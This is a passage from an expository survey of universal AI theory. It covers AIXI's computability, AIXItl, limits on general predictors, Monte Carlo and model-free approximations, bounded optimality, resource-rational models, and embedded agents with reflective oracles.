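The second obstacle arises when the agent's future has no end. Some of AIXI's candidate environments stop responding at some point, and Hutter's original definition for an endless future counted only the rewards in courses of events that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues without further rewards. Under the original definition, the agent takes the 0.01. Leike and Hutter replaced it with a definition that counts every reward the agent receives, which also makes the agent easier to approximate:

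| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Informed agent | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, fixed lifetime | Not computable; at most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI, endless future, original definition | Not limit computable; at most two levels above | Not limit computable; at most one level above |
| AIXI, endless future, new definition | Not computable; at most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |

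The first row assumes an environment that never stops responding. The entries "not limit computable" hold for particular reference machines.

The right-hand column shows the effect of not knowing μ. If the agent knows μ, a program can find a nearly optimal action and stop. If the agent has to use the universal prior, the best available program keeps revising its answer, and anyone who interrupts it doesn't know how far off the answer is.

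### AIXItl: a vote among all short programs

Hutter also looked for a version that finishes its calculation. His first idea was to keep only the environments whose programs have at most *l* bits and respond within *t* steps, and to search all possible futures as before. This takes about 2<sup>*l*</sup> times as much computation as the same brute-force search in one known environment. In chess, such an agent would outplay anyone who searches the game tree by brute force within time *t*, but brute-force players of this kind are very poor, so Hutter called the agent practically useless.

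AIXItl, his second attempt, searches through agents instead of environments. Every AI system that runs on a computer is a program that reads a history and produces an action, so a list of all short programs includes the good ones. Recognising them is difficult because the natural test, a program's expected reward under the universal prior, cannot be computed.

Hutter's solution is to make each program rate itself. Along with its action, a program has to state how much reward it can expect from now on, and somebody has to prove that it never claims more than the true value. AIXItl then works as follows:

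1. Write down every string of a fixed length *l*<sub>P</sub> and check whether it is a proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard all programs longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, run the remaining programs on the history so far. If a program does not answer within *t* steps, set its claim to zero.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim, observe the response and go back to step 3.

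The first two steps happen only once. Programs that report high values without overestimating them exist, because one can approximate the best possible value from below. A program can spend its time on this approximation and report the best lower bound it has found so far.

Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimate of its own future reward is at least as high as that of any program that has at most *l* bits, computes each output within *t* steps and has a proof, of length at most *l*<sub>P</sub>, that it never overestimates its reward. He concluded that, roughly speaking, AIXItl solves the problem of artificial intelligence if any computable solution exists.

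But the theorem compares the rewards that programs claim, not the rewards they would earn. Suppose one program would earn 0.9 but can justify a claim of only 0.2, while another would earn 0.5 and can justify 0.4. AIXItl follows the second. Hutter doubted that a sufficiently complex program could choose well without some kind of justification, but he admitted that this justification might not translate into a good estimate of expected reward. A program may also never overstate its expected reward and yet have no short proof of this. And since the winner can change in every cycle, a program may have to continue a strategy that another one started, which Hutter compared to taking over someone else's game of chess halfway through. The true values that the claims estimate are expected rewards under the universal prior, so a dogmatic prior would mislead AIXItl as well.

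The time per cycle is of order *t*·2<sup>*l*</sup>. Suppose each program may compute for one second, and a machine can run a billion billion programs at once. With *l* = 100 bits, about the length of thirteen typed characters, there are 2<sup>100</sup> programs, and running them all would take 40,000 years for each action. The proof search takes additional time of order *l*<sub>P</sub><sup>2</sup>·2<sup>*l*<sub>P</sub></sup>, and proofs are typically much longer than the programs they are about. With proofs of 1,000 bits, there would be about 10<sup>301</sup> strings to check. Hutter wrote that he would accept the factor 2<sup>*l*</sup> "without further comments". His method for removing it adds an even larger fixed computation time.

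Hutter's example of an encrypted message shows that AIXI's definition ignores computation. The encryption uses the public product of two large primes. The rule for recovering the message has a short description (find the two primes, then decrypt), so AIXI needs very little data to learn it, even though finding the primes takes an impractical amount of computation. AIXItl could in theory find them during its setup, but no practical setup time would be long enough. Hutter granted that he seemed to have moved the problem of AI to a different level, but he still considered reducing it to "(mere) computational questions" a real result.

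### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

In the preface to his thesis, Legg wrote that every practical method derived from these theories had been "a mere shadow" of the original. He asked whether researchers had just not found the right way to turn the theory into a practical method, or whether something more fundamental prevented it. His answer comes from *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), on which he based the thesis's fifth chapter. The paper concerns programs that read the beginning of a sequence of bits and predict the next bit. A program learns a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point, however late. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program for it.

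For every predictor there is a sequence that it always gets wrong. A program can produce this sequence by repeatedly running the predictor and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The program needs only the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity above *n*. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be at least *n*, minus a constant. Random predictions don't help, because the sequence can always continue with the bit that the predictor considers less likely.

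Legg also showed that a predictor of roughly this size is enough. It stores one number, the count of programs of up to *n* bits that produce an endless sequence. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits until that many have produced enough output, so it never waits for one that has stalled. It then predicts using a program whose output matches the data. The number takes about *n* bits to write down, and no program could compute it for every *n*.

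The bound applies only to predictors that learn *all* sequences up to a given complexity. A program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, even if it begins with a million random bits. The sequences that force a predictor to be complex are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proved that one small, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose *n*th bit some program can produce within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for all large enough *n*. After reading 100 bits, however, this predictor runs every program of up to 100 bits for up to 2<sup>101</sup> steps each before it makes its next prediction. A short general predictor can therefore learn the sequences that anyone could actually compute, but it can't do so in a reasonable time. If computing time counts as part of complexity, Legg's original argument applies again, because producing the opposite of a prediction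 takes hardly any longer than making the prediction.

AIXItl is subject to the same bound. Its program is short, since increasing *t*, *l* or *l*<sub>P</sub> only means writing larger numbers into it. For any choice of these numbers, there is a fairly simple sequence that AIXItl predicts wrongly at every step. This doesn't contradict Hutter's theorem. The obvious way to compute the sequence is to run AIXItl itself, which takes much longer than the *t* steps that AIXItl allows its competitors.

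Legg's second theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about powerful predictors. Suppose a program searches through all the proofs in a formal system where only true statements can be proved. When it finds a proof that some particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*, it prints that predictor. The program consists of a fixed part and the number *n*, and a million takes only 20 bits to write down. If the search succeeded for *n* = 1,000,000, the predictor's complexity would therefore be little more than the length of the fixed part. But by the first theorem, its complexity must be about a million, so the search never succeeds. Such predictors exist, but the formal system contains no proof that any particular program is one of them.

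Legg estimated that, for reasonable formal systems and reference machines, this happens from a complexity of around 1,000 bits, or only 125 bytes. He concluded that beyond some point, researchers must develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. He extended both results to agents that act, because choosing an action for its future rewards requires predicting those rewards. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about narrower classes of sequences, and the approximations of AIXI that people have run rely on such classes.

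### The Monte Carlo approximation

In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, which replaced both of AIXI's impossible steps with feasible ones. The resulting program is called MC-AIXI-CTW.

The program MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the class of all computable environments with those in which the next bit depends on a limited number of preceding bits. It records actions, observations and rewards as bits. Each candidate environment is a tree of questions about the recent past. One tree might use only the last bit, while another also uses the bit before it if the last one was a 1. There are 677 such trees with a depth of up to four and 458,330 with a depth of up to five. A method called context tree weighting computes the Bayesian average over all of them without going through them one by one, and its time per bit grows only in proportion to the depth. Like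 the universal prior, the method gives more weight to simpler candidates.

MC-AIXI-CTW plans with a tree search over simulated futures, much like POMCP. The main difference is that POMCP requires a simulator, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW learns its own from experience.

One of its test problems is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, every move has an expected reward of 0 when the opponent plays at random. But scissors loses only to rock, and after that loss the agent is sure to win the next round with paper. Playing scissors in every random round earns an average of 0.25 per round. An agent that moves at random in those rounds and exploits the opponent only when it happens to lose to rock would average 0.1. To find the better strategy, the agent has to learn the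 opponent's habit and then plan two moves ahead.

The program also played the games that Hutter reported on in 2012, including Kuhn poker, and had to find a goal on a four-by-four grid. *A Model-Free Universal AI*, which also used three of these problems (rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the grid), states that Veness and colleagues showed their program can reach optimal performance on all three, given enough computing time.

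Hutter wrote in 2012 that this work had muted the critique that universal AI is only a theory. The work shows that a program derived from AIXI can run, but not that the program keeps AIXI's generality. If each step takes 8 bits to record, a tree of depth 32 covers only the last four steps. The agent then can't learn that a key it picked up twenty steps ago opens the door in front of it, unless something in those four steps still indicates that it has the key. The candidates do include the rock-paper-scissors opponent, because its habit depends only on the previous round.

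In 2017 John Aslanides, Leike and Hutter used AIXIjs, a browser-based demonstration program, to compare several universal agents on small grids. The candidate environments differed mainly in where the reward was. The Thompson-sampling agent did worse than the Bayes-optimal one, partly because it repeatedly committed to a single guess about the reward's location. These experiments show how the agents differ, but they used too few candidate environments to test how well any of the agents would scale.

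### An agent without a world model

MC-AIXI-CTW spends much of its computing time simulating futures. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proposes an agent called AIQI that instead predicts its own return for each possible action, without modeling the environment or predicting its next observation. The return is the discounted reward it will collect over the next *H* steps if it takes that action and then continues to behave as usual. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted return but occasionally acts at random.

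AIQI is still Bayesian, but its candidates are rules that assign probabilities to returns, given a history and an action. The return of an action is known only *H* steps later, so AIQI uses at least *H* predictors in turn. By the time each one has to predict again, the return it last predicted is known.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that AIQI eventually stays within any chosen margin ε of the optimal value. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this in all computable environments if ε is below 1/4. AIQI avoids this limit by exploring at random. The proof first shows that AIQI's predicted returns become accurate, so the agent almost always takes the action that is best given its own later behaviour. This also holds in the futures it might reach over the next steps, and discounting makes the more distant future unimportant, so only a small loss can remain.

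Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9. AIQI can then meet the theorem's conditions by looking 66 steps ahead, distinguishing 1,000 levels of return, using 104 predictors and acting at random once in a thousand steps. Because it never stops exploring, it will eventually fall into any trap that a random action can reach. It still counts as optimal under the theorem when this happens, as it would under other kinds of asymptotic optimality.

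The theorem also assumes that AIQI's candidates include the true probabilities of its returns. Those probabilities depend on how AIQI behaves, which depends on its candidates. *A Model-Free Universal AI* satisfies this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Dropping the world model is therefore not enough to make the universal agent an ordinary program.

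AIQI can also choose badly when it learns from someone else's behaviour, because it has no model of its environment. In a game of two moves with several buttons, suppose that pressing the first button twice gives 1, pressing it once and then another gives 0, and starting with any other button gives 0.3. AIQI watches a player who, after pressing the first button, presses it again only 15% of the time. Starting with the first button therefore appears to be worth 0.15, and AIQI prefers a different one, however long it watches. An agent with a model of the game would learn what the second press does and collect the 1. Hutter's self-optimisation theorem covers this situation for AIXI, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* uses a similar game to prove that AIQI has no such guarantee.

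A computable version, AIQI-CTW, uses context tree weighting to predict returns and has been tested on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the small grid. Averaged over eight runs, it did better than MC-AIXI-CTW in all three for the same computing time. MC-AIXI-CTW had 10,000 steps of experience in each run and AIQI-CTW had 100,000, so the comparison measures how efficiently they use computing time, not data. To keep the running time manageable, the experimenters shortened MC-AIXI-CTW's runs and reduced its simulations on the grid to 40 per action. AIQI-CTW looked between 2 and 12 steps ahead and distinguished 9 or 13 levels of return, which is far from the settings the theorem requires.

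Genewein and colleagues see AIQI as evidence that a good enough predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, and some researchers hope to train neural networks to be such predictors. Other proposals make the universal prior computable by giving less weight to slow programs, but Genewein and colleagues consider these impractical too. Brute-force approximations of AIXI improve with more computing power, but steady gains in intelligence would require very rapidly growing amounts of it. Genewein and colleagues judged in 2026 that practical algorithms that scale had yet to be found, perhaps much as thermodynamics doesn't immediately show how to build a modern combustion engine.

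## Optimal programs instead of optimal actions

The difficulty of scaling AIXI down led some researchers to question the standard behind it. In the preface to his doctoral thesis, *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (2010), Pedro Ortega recalls being astonished by Hutter's work, which he took to be the optimal solution to artificial intelligence. He then found that the more general approximations could handle only toy problems. He also could not use the theory of rationality to explain how spiders build webs and bees navigate complex terrain with so few resources. He went back to the foundations of the theory instead of looking for a better approximation.

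In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) had already argued that perfect rationality "imposes fundamentally unsatisfiable requirements". They wanted a standard that engineers can provably meet and that makes a system worth having. An agent that always takes the best action instantly would be worth having, but choosing an action takes time, so nobody can build such an agent except for trivial environments. They thought this gap between theory and practice was why people who build AI systems often ignore the theory and rely on trial and error.

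### Four standards for one chess move

Suppose a chess computer has three minutes for its next move and loses the game if it takes longer. Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards it might meet:

- Perfect rationality. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed, without any delay. The informed agent and AIXI both belong here. At the board, such an agent plays the best move immediately.
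- Calculative rationality. The program eventually returns the action that was best when it began to think. An exhaustive search of the game tree does this, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the computer loses on time.
- Metalevel rationality. The system finds the best combination of calculations and action. It examines exactly those positions that lead it to the best move it can justify within three minutes.
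- Bounded optimality. The computer runs whichever program has the highest expected score over all the games it will face, among all the programs it can run. That program may play a bad move in this position if the shortcut responsible gains more points in other games.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed something like the metalevel standard in 1971. He called it type II rationality and defined it as maximising expected utility with the costs of deliberation taken into account. Oddly, when this standard is applied to a single decision, a system that always picks the right calculations would usually play the same move as a perfectly rational agent. It could examine just the few lines of play that reveal the best move, so all the difficulty would lie in choosing those lines.

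*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) turns this into a general objection. Let *U*(π) be the utility of a policy π and *C*(π) the cost of evaluating it. An agent that maximises *U*(π) − *C*(π) has replaced one utility function with another and must again find an exact maximum. Finding it has its own cost, which the agent would have to subtract in turn, and so on without end. Real chess programs stop the regress with a simple rule, such as a limit on how many moves to look ahead, but nothing guarantees that the rule is a good one.

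### The best program for a given machine

Bounded optimality avoids the regress because the designer, not the agent, does the optimising. Let *M* be a machine and *L<sub>M</sub>* the finite set of programs it can run. The designer has a set **E** of possible environments, each with a probability *p*(*E*). If *U*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the utility of what happens when *M* runs program *l* in environment *E*, the bounded-optimal program is

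$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in L_M}\ \sum_{E\in\mathbf{E}}p(E)\,U(l,M,E)$$

The formula has no separate penalty for computation time because *U* already includes the effects of delay. The environment continues to run while the program computes, and the machine does nothing or repeats its last action until the program reaches a decision. For example, a chess program that computes for too long loses on time.

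Perfect rationality uses the same average but takes the maximum over every rule for turning observations into actions, including rules that no program on *M* can follow in time. Since *L<sub>M</sub>* is finite, a best program always exists, and the machine can run it by definition. But there are too many programs to try them all, since a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any of 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. AIXItl also selects among programs, but it needs far more time than the programs it compares.

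Choosing programs instead of actions can lead to different behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither betrays than if both do. If they play a fixed number of rounds and have unlimited computing power, the only equilibrium is to betray each other every time. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Abraham Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple machines with limited memory.

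### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian showed how to construct bounded-optimal programs for a machine that sorts letters. The machine has to read the postcode on each letter and choose a bin before the next letter arrives. It has a set of recognisers, each with a known running time and accuracy, and a program is a fixed sequence of them. When the next letter is about to arrive, the machine uses the answer of the most accurate recogniser that has finished.

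Take a quick recogniser that needs 1 second and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one that needs 4 seconds and is right 90% of the time. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and any other letter 0. The best program then depends on how time matters:

| Time pressure | Quick only | Slow only | Quick, then slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter always comes after 4.5 seconds | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
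| No deadline, but each second costs 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Next letter comes at a random time within 10 seconds | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

Russell and Subramanian proved that a single recogniser is always enough when the deadline is known or there is a fixed penalty per second. If the deadline is random, a sequence can be better because the machine has a rough answer ready when the next letter comes early. They gave a dynamic programming algorithm that finds the best sequence in time proportional to the recognisers' total running time multiplied by the square of their number.

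In a simulation with 40 recognisers, both the best sequence and the best single recogniser performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence was about 7% better with no additional computing power. The simulation used a simple formula in which accuracy rises smoothly with running time, so the 7% was not measured on real letters. The optimality proof covers only fixed sequences, not a program that inspects the handwriting before choosing which recogniser to run.

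### Optimal up to a faster machine

Exact bounded optimality is difficult to prove for richer sets of programs. Computer scientists have a similar problem with ordinary algorithms, and usually ignore constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined asymptotic bounded optimality. A program *l* has this property if there are fixed numbers *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every rival program *l′* and every level of complexity *n* above *n*₀,

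$$V^*(l,\,kM,\,n)\ \ge\ V^*(l',\,M,\,n)$$

Here *V*\* is a program's lowest value in any environment of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster. A program with this property may do worse than another program on the same machine, but a fixed increase in speed is enough to make up the difference, however complex the environment becomes. The definition sets no limit on *k*, and Russell and Subramanian concede that an enormous *k* would make the property worthless.

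They also showed how to build one program for many kinds of time pressure, if the designer already has a good program for each known deadline. The combined program runs the one for a 1-second deadline, then the ones for 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. Suppose the real deadline turns out to be 5 seconds. The 8-second program does at least as well as the best 5-second program, and running all four takes at most 15 seconds, or less than 4 seconds on a machine four times as fast. A fourfold increase in speed is enough for any deadline. (If the component programs are themselves optimal only on a faster machine, the two factors multiply.)

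The combined program also needs a stopping condition. A signal at the deadline is enough. If there is no signal and delay makes the answer less valuable, the designer has to supply an aspiration level, meaning an answer quality at which the program stops.

### Good enough, and the price of information

The economist Herbert Simon introduced aspiration levels in the 1950s. He observed that people and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate, and proposed that they "satisfice", meaning that they search until they find an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house might set an aspiration level of £300,000 and accept the first offer above it, without working out the best selling strategy. Russell and Subramanian agree that this describes many real decisions, but object that it provides no general method for designing agents. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level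 for some problems, but they kept the rest of the design fixed.

Researchers disagree about whether satisficing is a kind of optimisation. If the seller had to calculate the ideal threshold, taking into account the effort of calculating it, she would face the regress again. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, reply that a limited agent need not reason about its limits. It searches at random until its resources run out, and an observer can then describe it *as if* it were trading utility against effort. They illustrate this with an urn of balls numbered from 1 to 10, in which high numbers are rare. More draws raise the highest number seen, but by less and less, and if each draw reduces the payoff by 0.02, it is best to stop after about 35.

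Their general formula describes an agent that starts with a habit, *p*₀(*x*), which is its probability of choosing option *x* before it deliberates. Deliberation changes the habit into new probabilities *p*(*x*), which maximise

$$\sum_x p(x)\Bigl[\,U(x)-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\bigl(\log p(x)-\log p_0(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The average of *U*(*x*) is the expected utility. The average difference between the two logarithms measures how far the agent has moved from its habit, and 1/β is the price of moving. The solution is

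$$p(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_{x'}p_0(x')\,e^{\beta U(x')}}$$

For the workshop manager, running the machine was worth 1, repairing it 4 and inspecting it first 6.06. If she initially favours none of these options, she picks each a third of the time at β = 0. At β = 0.5 she inspects in 70% of cases, repairs in 25% and runs the machine in 5 or 6%. At β = 2 she inspects 98% of the time, and as β grows without limit she becomes perfectly rational.

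*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* calls agents "bounded-optimal" if they make this trade-off as well as possible, which is different from being the best program on a machine.

The definition in that 2020 paper bases the penalty on the change in choice probabilities, without reference to the program or machine that computes it. Two algorithms that end with the same probabilities therefore receive the same penalty, even if one takes a second and the other a year. Ortega and Braun leave the connection to running time and memory for future work.

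### Resource-rational minds and models

Psychologists have applied similar ideas to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose to understand human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. On this view, a systematic error may come from a shortcut that saves enough effort to outweigh the loss of accuracy. Griffiths, in *Humans*, describes the approach as closely related to bounded optimality. The main difference is that the designer of a mail sorter starts with knowledge of the machine and works out the program, while a psychologist starts with the behaviour and has to work out the mind's limits.

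In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) looked for resource rationality in language models. They gave four models 3,000 puzzles, each with 3 to 16 variables and a record of several trials. Two of the variables determined the outcome through a known logical rule, and the model had to find the pair. It could test one pair after another, which requires little memory, or go through the trials and eliminate every pair that didn't fit.

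Elimination works especially well for some rules. With 16 variables there are 120 possible pairs. A positive trial with eight variables on leaves 28 of those pairs if the rule is "both must be on", but 64 if the rule is "exactly one must be on".

The models mostly tested pairs one by one when there were three variables, and shifted towards elimination when there were more. The shift was weaker for "exactly one" and its opposite, and the Qwen models almost never used elimination for these rules. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges when models reason at length, even if nobody rewards them for saving effort.

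The evidence for this conclusion is limited. A statistical model using the number of pairs, the number of trials and their interaction had a pseudo-R² of 0.160, where 0 means that these variables don't improve the model's fit. Another language model classified the strategies and agreed with human labels in 86% of a test sample. More importantly, the experiment didn't measure the resources each strategy requires independently of which one the models chose. Ortega and colleagues point out that for any policy, one can construct an objective that makes it optimal. Without a separate measure of resource use, a shift in strategy is consistent with both resource rationality and patterns the models learned from worked solutions in their training data.

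A language model can often answer better if it generates more text first, so its developers face this trade-off too. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) states the problem as maximising task performance plus a weighted term for efficiency. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for deliberating, which is close to Good's idea. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) traces such work back to bounded optimality and examines how to allocate computation while the request is still changing.

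*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) attributes each measured success rate to the combination of a model, its reasoning protocol, the tasks, the information and tools available, the surrounding software and the budget, not to the model alone. The basic allowance is 131,072 tokens (short pieces of text) for a mathematics or programming problem and 393,216 for a longer task in which the model acts as an agent. Russell and Subramanian's definition likewise assigns a value to each combination of program, machine and environments. But measuring several protocols doesn't show that the best of those tested is optimal.

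### Harder to find than to run

Finding the best program may be harder than finding the best action. Russell and Subramanian accept that strict bounded optimality is probably difficult to achieve for larger sets of programs. Their definition guarantees that the machine can run the best program, but not that anyone can find it. The designer has to search only once, however, while the program may sort millions of letters. This helps if the search is feasible, as it is with 40 recognisers, but not with 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> chess programs, unless the designer can exclude nearly all of them without testing them.

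One can also prove useful results about limited agents without claiming that they are optimal. *The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 1992) describes a forecaster who cannot compute a Bayesian mixture and can consider only two models at a time. The forecaster keeps whichever is more probable given the data, then compares it with another. If there are finitely many models and she returns to each infinitely often, her forecasts converge to those of the full mixture. But she has to remember all past data, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long convergence takes.

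Bounded optimality still requires a probability for each environment. If the designer of the mail sorter expects letters every 4.5 seconds, the slow recogniser alone is optimal. If letters actually arrive every 3 seconds, that recogniser never finishes and sorts nothing. A mail sorter's designer can measure how often letters arrive. Russell and Subramanian also prove that if a learning method finds nearly the best recognisers and estimates their accuracy well, the resulting program is nearly optimal. The proof assumes that future letters resemble past ones, which they consider too restrictive for agents whose own learning changes what they encounter.

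For a general agent, bounded optimality does not reduce the problem of choosing a prior. Leike and Hutter showed that under some universal priors, doing nothing has nearly the highest possible value. A program that does nothing can run on any machine, so under such a prior it would also be nearly bounded-optimal.

The best program also depends on the machine. If letters arrive every 3 seconds, the quick recogniser is better, but on a processor twice as fast the slow one finishes in 2 seconds and becomes the better choice. This objection is weaker than the similar one against AIXI, because *M* is the computer that will run the program, whereas somebody has to choose AIXI's reference machine. Russell and Subramanian speculate, without proof, that good designs will stay much the same over a wide range of machines, as long as these are neither very small nor powerful enough to compute perfect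 decisions.

### What the change of standard achieves

Bounded optimality is most useful for specifying the goal. Every real chess program falls short of perfect rationality, and on a given computer much of that shortfall is unavoidable. But if a program falls short of bounded optimality, a better program exists for the same computer, so someone could in principle correct the shortfall.

The theory supplies a procedure only in small cases such as the mail sorter, but it can also explain some features of working systems, such as why a quick recogniser should run before a slow one, or why a chess program should stop searching before it has found the best move. Such an explanation needs independent evidence that the system is close to optimal, because a feature can be accidental or copied by the designer.

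We can use the best program's value as an upper limit when predicting what any program can achieve on that machine in those environments. This limit can be much lower than the perfectly rational agent's value, and so more informative, but nobody knows what it is for chess on an ordinary computer. Testing an existing program gives a lower limit on the best program's value. The definition doesn't include an estimate of the gap between these limits, so we can't use it to determine how capable a particular program is or how much a better one could gain.

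## Agents that are part of their environment

Russell and Subramanian's definition accounts for the time a program takes, but it assumes that nothing in the environment can interfere with the machine running it. Real agents have no such protection. A robot can damage its own processor, and a trading program competes with other programs that try to predict it.

The theory relies on the agent being separate from its environment in three places. The recursion compares possible actions while holding the environment's probabilities fixed, so the agent's choice is never evidence about which environment it is in. The recursion also assumes that the agent will choose optimally at every later step, whatever happens to it. And the prior covers only environments, so the agent has no hypotheses about itself.

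### A robot that can break itself

Suppose a robot works for two days. Today it can do a normal job for a reward of 1 or a heavy job for 1.2, but the heavy job overheats its processor. Tomorrow it has to press one of two buttons. It knows which button gives a reward of 1 and which gives nothing, but with an overheated processor it will press one at random. The recursion values the heavy job at 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 and the normal job at 1 + 1 = 2, because it assumes the robot will press the right button tomorrow in either case. The heavy job is actually worth 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7.

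The designer can correct this by treating the damage as part of the environment. In the new description, after the robot overheats, the buttons respond as if someone had pressed one at random. The recursion then gives the right value of 1.7, and the robot chooses the normal job. This works only if the designer knows about the damage beforehand. AIXI's candidates include environments of this kind, but a robot that has never overheated may have little evidence for them before the damage occurs.

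Damage can also stop the agent completely. Because some of AIXI's candidate environments stop responding, the probabilities of the possible next responses can add up to less than one. The missing probability is sometimes interpreted as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the environment ends before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, and each later reward has half the weight of the one before. Always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1.

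This calculation treats death as a reward of zero forever, so whether the agent avoids death depends on whether its rewards are positive. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, action 1 is worth −2 and action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent now prefers action 2, which may kill it. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work that described suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards.

Wyeth and Hutter consider it just as natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance. A candidate program may stop making predictions even though the world goes on. The agent then has a set of possible distributions, which assign the missing probability to different futures. Wyeth and Hutter calculate expected utility with a Choquet integral, which here amounts to assuming the worst possible future wherever the predictions stop. If the lowest possible reward in the example is 0, action 2 is still worth 2/3.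 After we subtract 3 from every reward, the worst future gives −3 at each step, which makes action 2 worth −7/3. The safe action is worth −2, so the agent still chooses it.

They prove that this method reproduces the usual value function as a special case and also works for goals other than collecting an external reward. But they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program can get stuck for reasons unrelated to the robot's hardware.

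### Two agents that predict each other

In the game of matching pennies, Anna and Ben each choose heads or tails. Anna wins if they choose the same side, and otherwise Ben wins. Suppose each uses a program that simulates the other's and picks the best reply. Anna's program simulates Ben's, which simulates Anna's, and so on, so neither ever makes a choice. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to *The Princess Bride*, in which a character tries to work out which of two cups contains poison by guessing what his opponent thinks he will think.

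The players could instead learn about each other by playing repeatedly. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of a known repeated game eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. The theorem requires each player's prior to give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, which is the grain of truth condition applied to players.

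AIXI can't meet this condition when it plays against another AIXI. Since AIXI is not computable, its candidates include neither its opponent nor an exact model of itself.

Adding the missing agent to the list of candidates may not solve the problem. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, this changes the players' beliefs and therefore their best strategies, which may again be missing from the list. The list has to contain the optimal strategies of players who use that same list. The "grain of truth problem" is to find a large list with this property.

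Small lists of strategies that include the best reply to any mix of their members are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every strategy on it cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, the best reply is also on the list. But if we add "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best reply is not always on the list.

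### How a reflective oracle stops the regress

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a much larger class, which includes all computable strategies. They used a reflective oracle, the device on which the theorem about AIQI also relies. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced it, and for programs that can toss coins it works as follows:

1. A program asks the oracle whether some program *T* prints 1 with a probability greater than *p*.
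2. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random.
3. If *T* sometimes runs forever without printing anything, the oracle divides the missing probability between 0 and 1.

Random answers prevent a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will print 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always print 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the rules allow random answers at that probability.

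Instead of simulating Ben's program, Anna's can query different values of *p* to find out how likely Ben's is to choose heads. Ben's program can do the same, and neither gets stuck.

The agent now considers every environment that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. Leike and colleagues prove that the Bayesian mixture of these environments is one of them. The agent can use this mixture to calculate the value of each action to any precision, and the oracle also removes the problem of ties that AIXI faces. Suppose heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent constructs a program that prints 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65 and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. The answer is yes, so the agent chooses heads. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2, and either answer leads to an optimal action.

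The Bayes-optimal agent is therefore itself a program with access to the oracle. Its candidate environments include those that contain other agents of the same kind, which solves the grain of truth problem.

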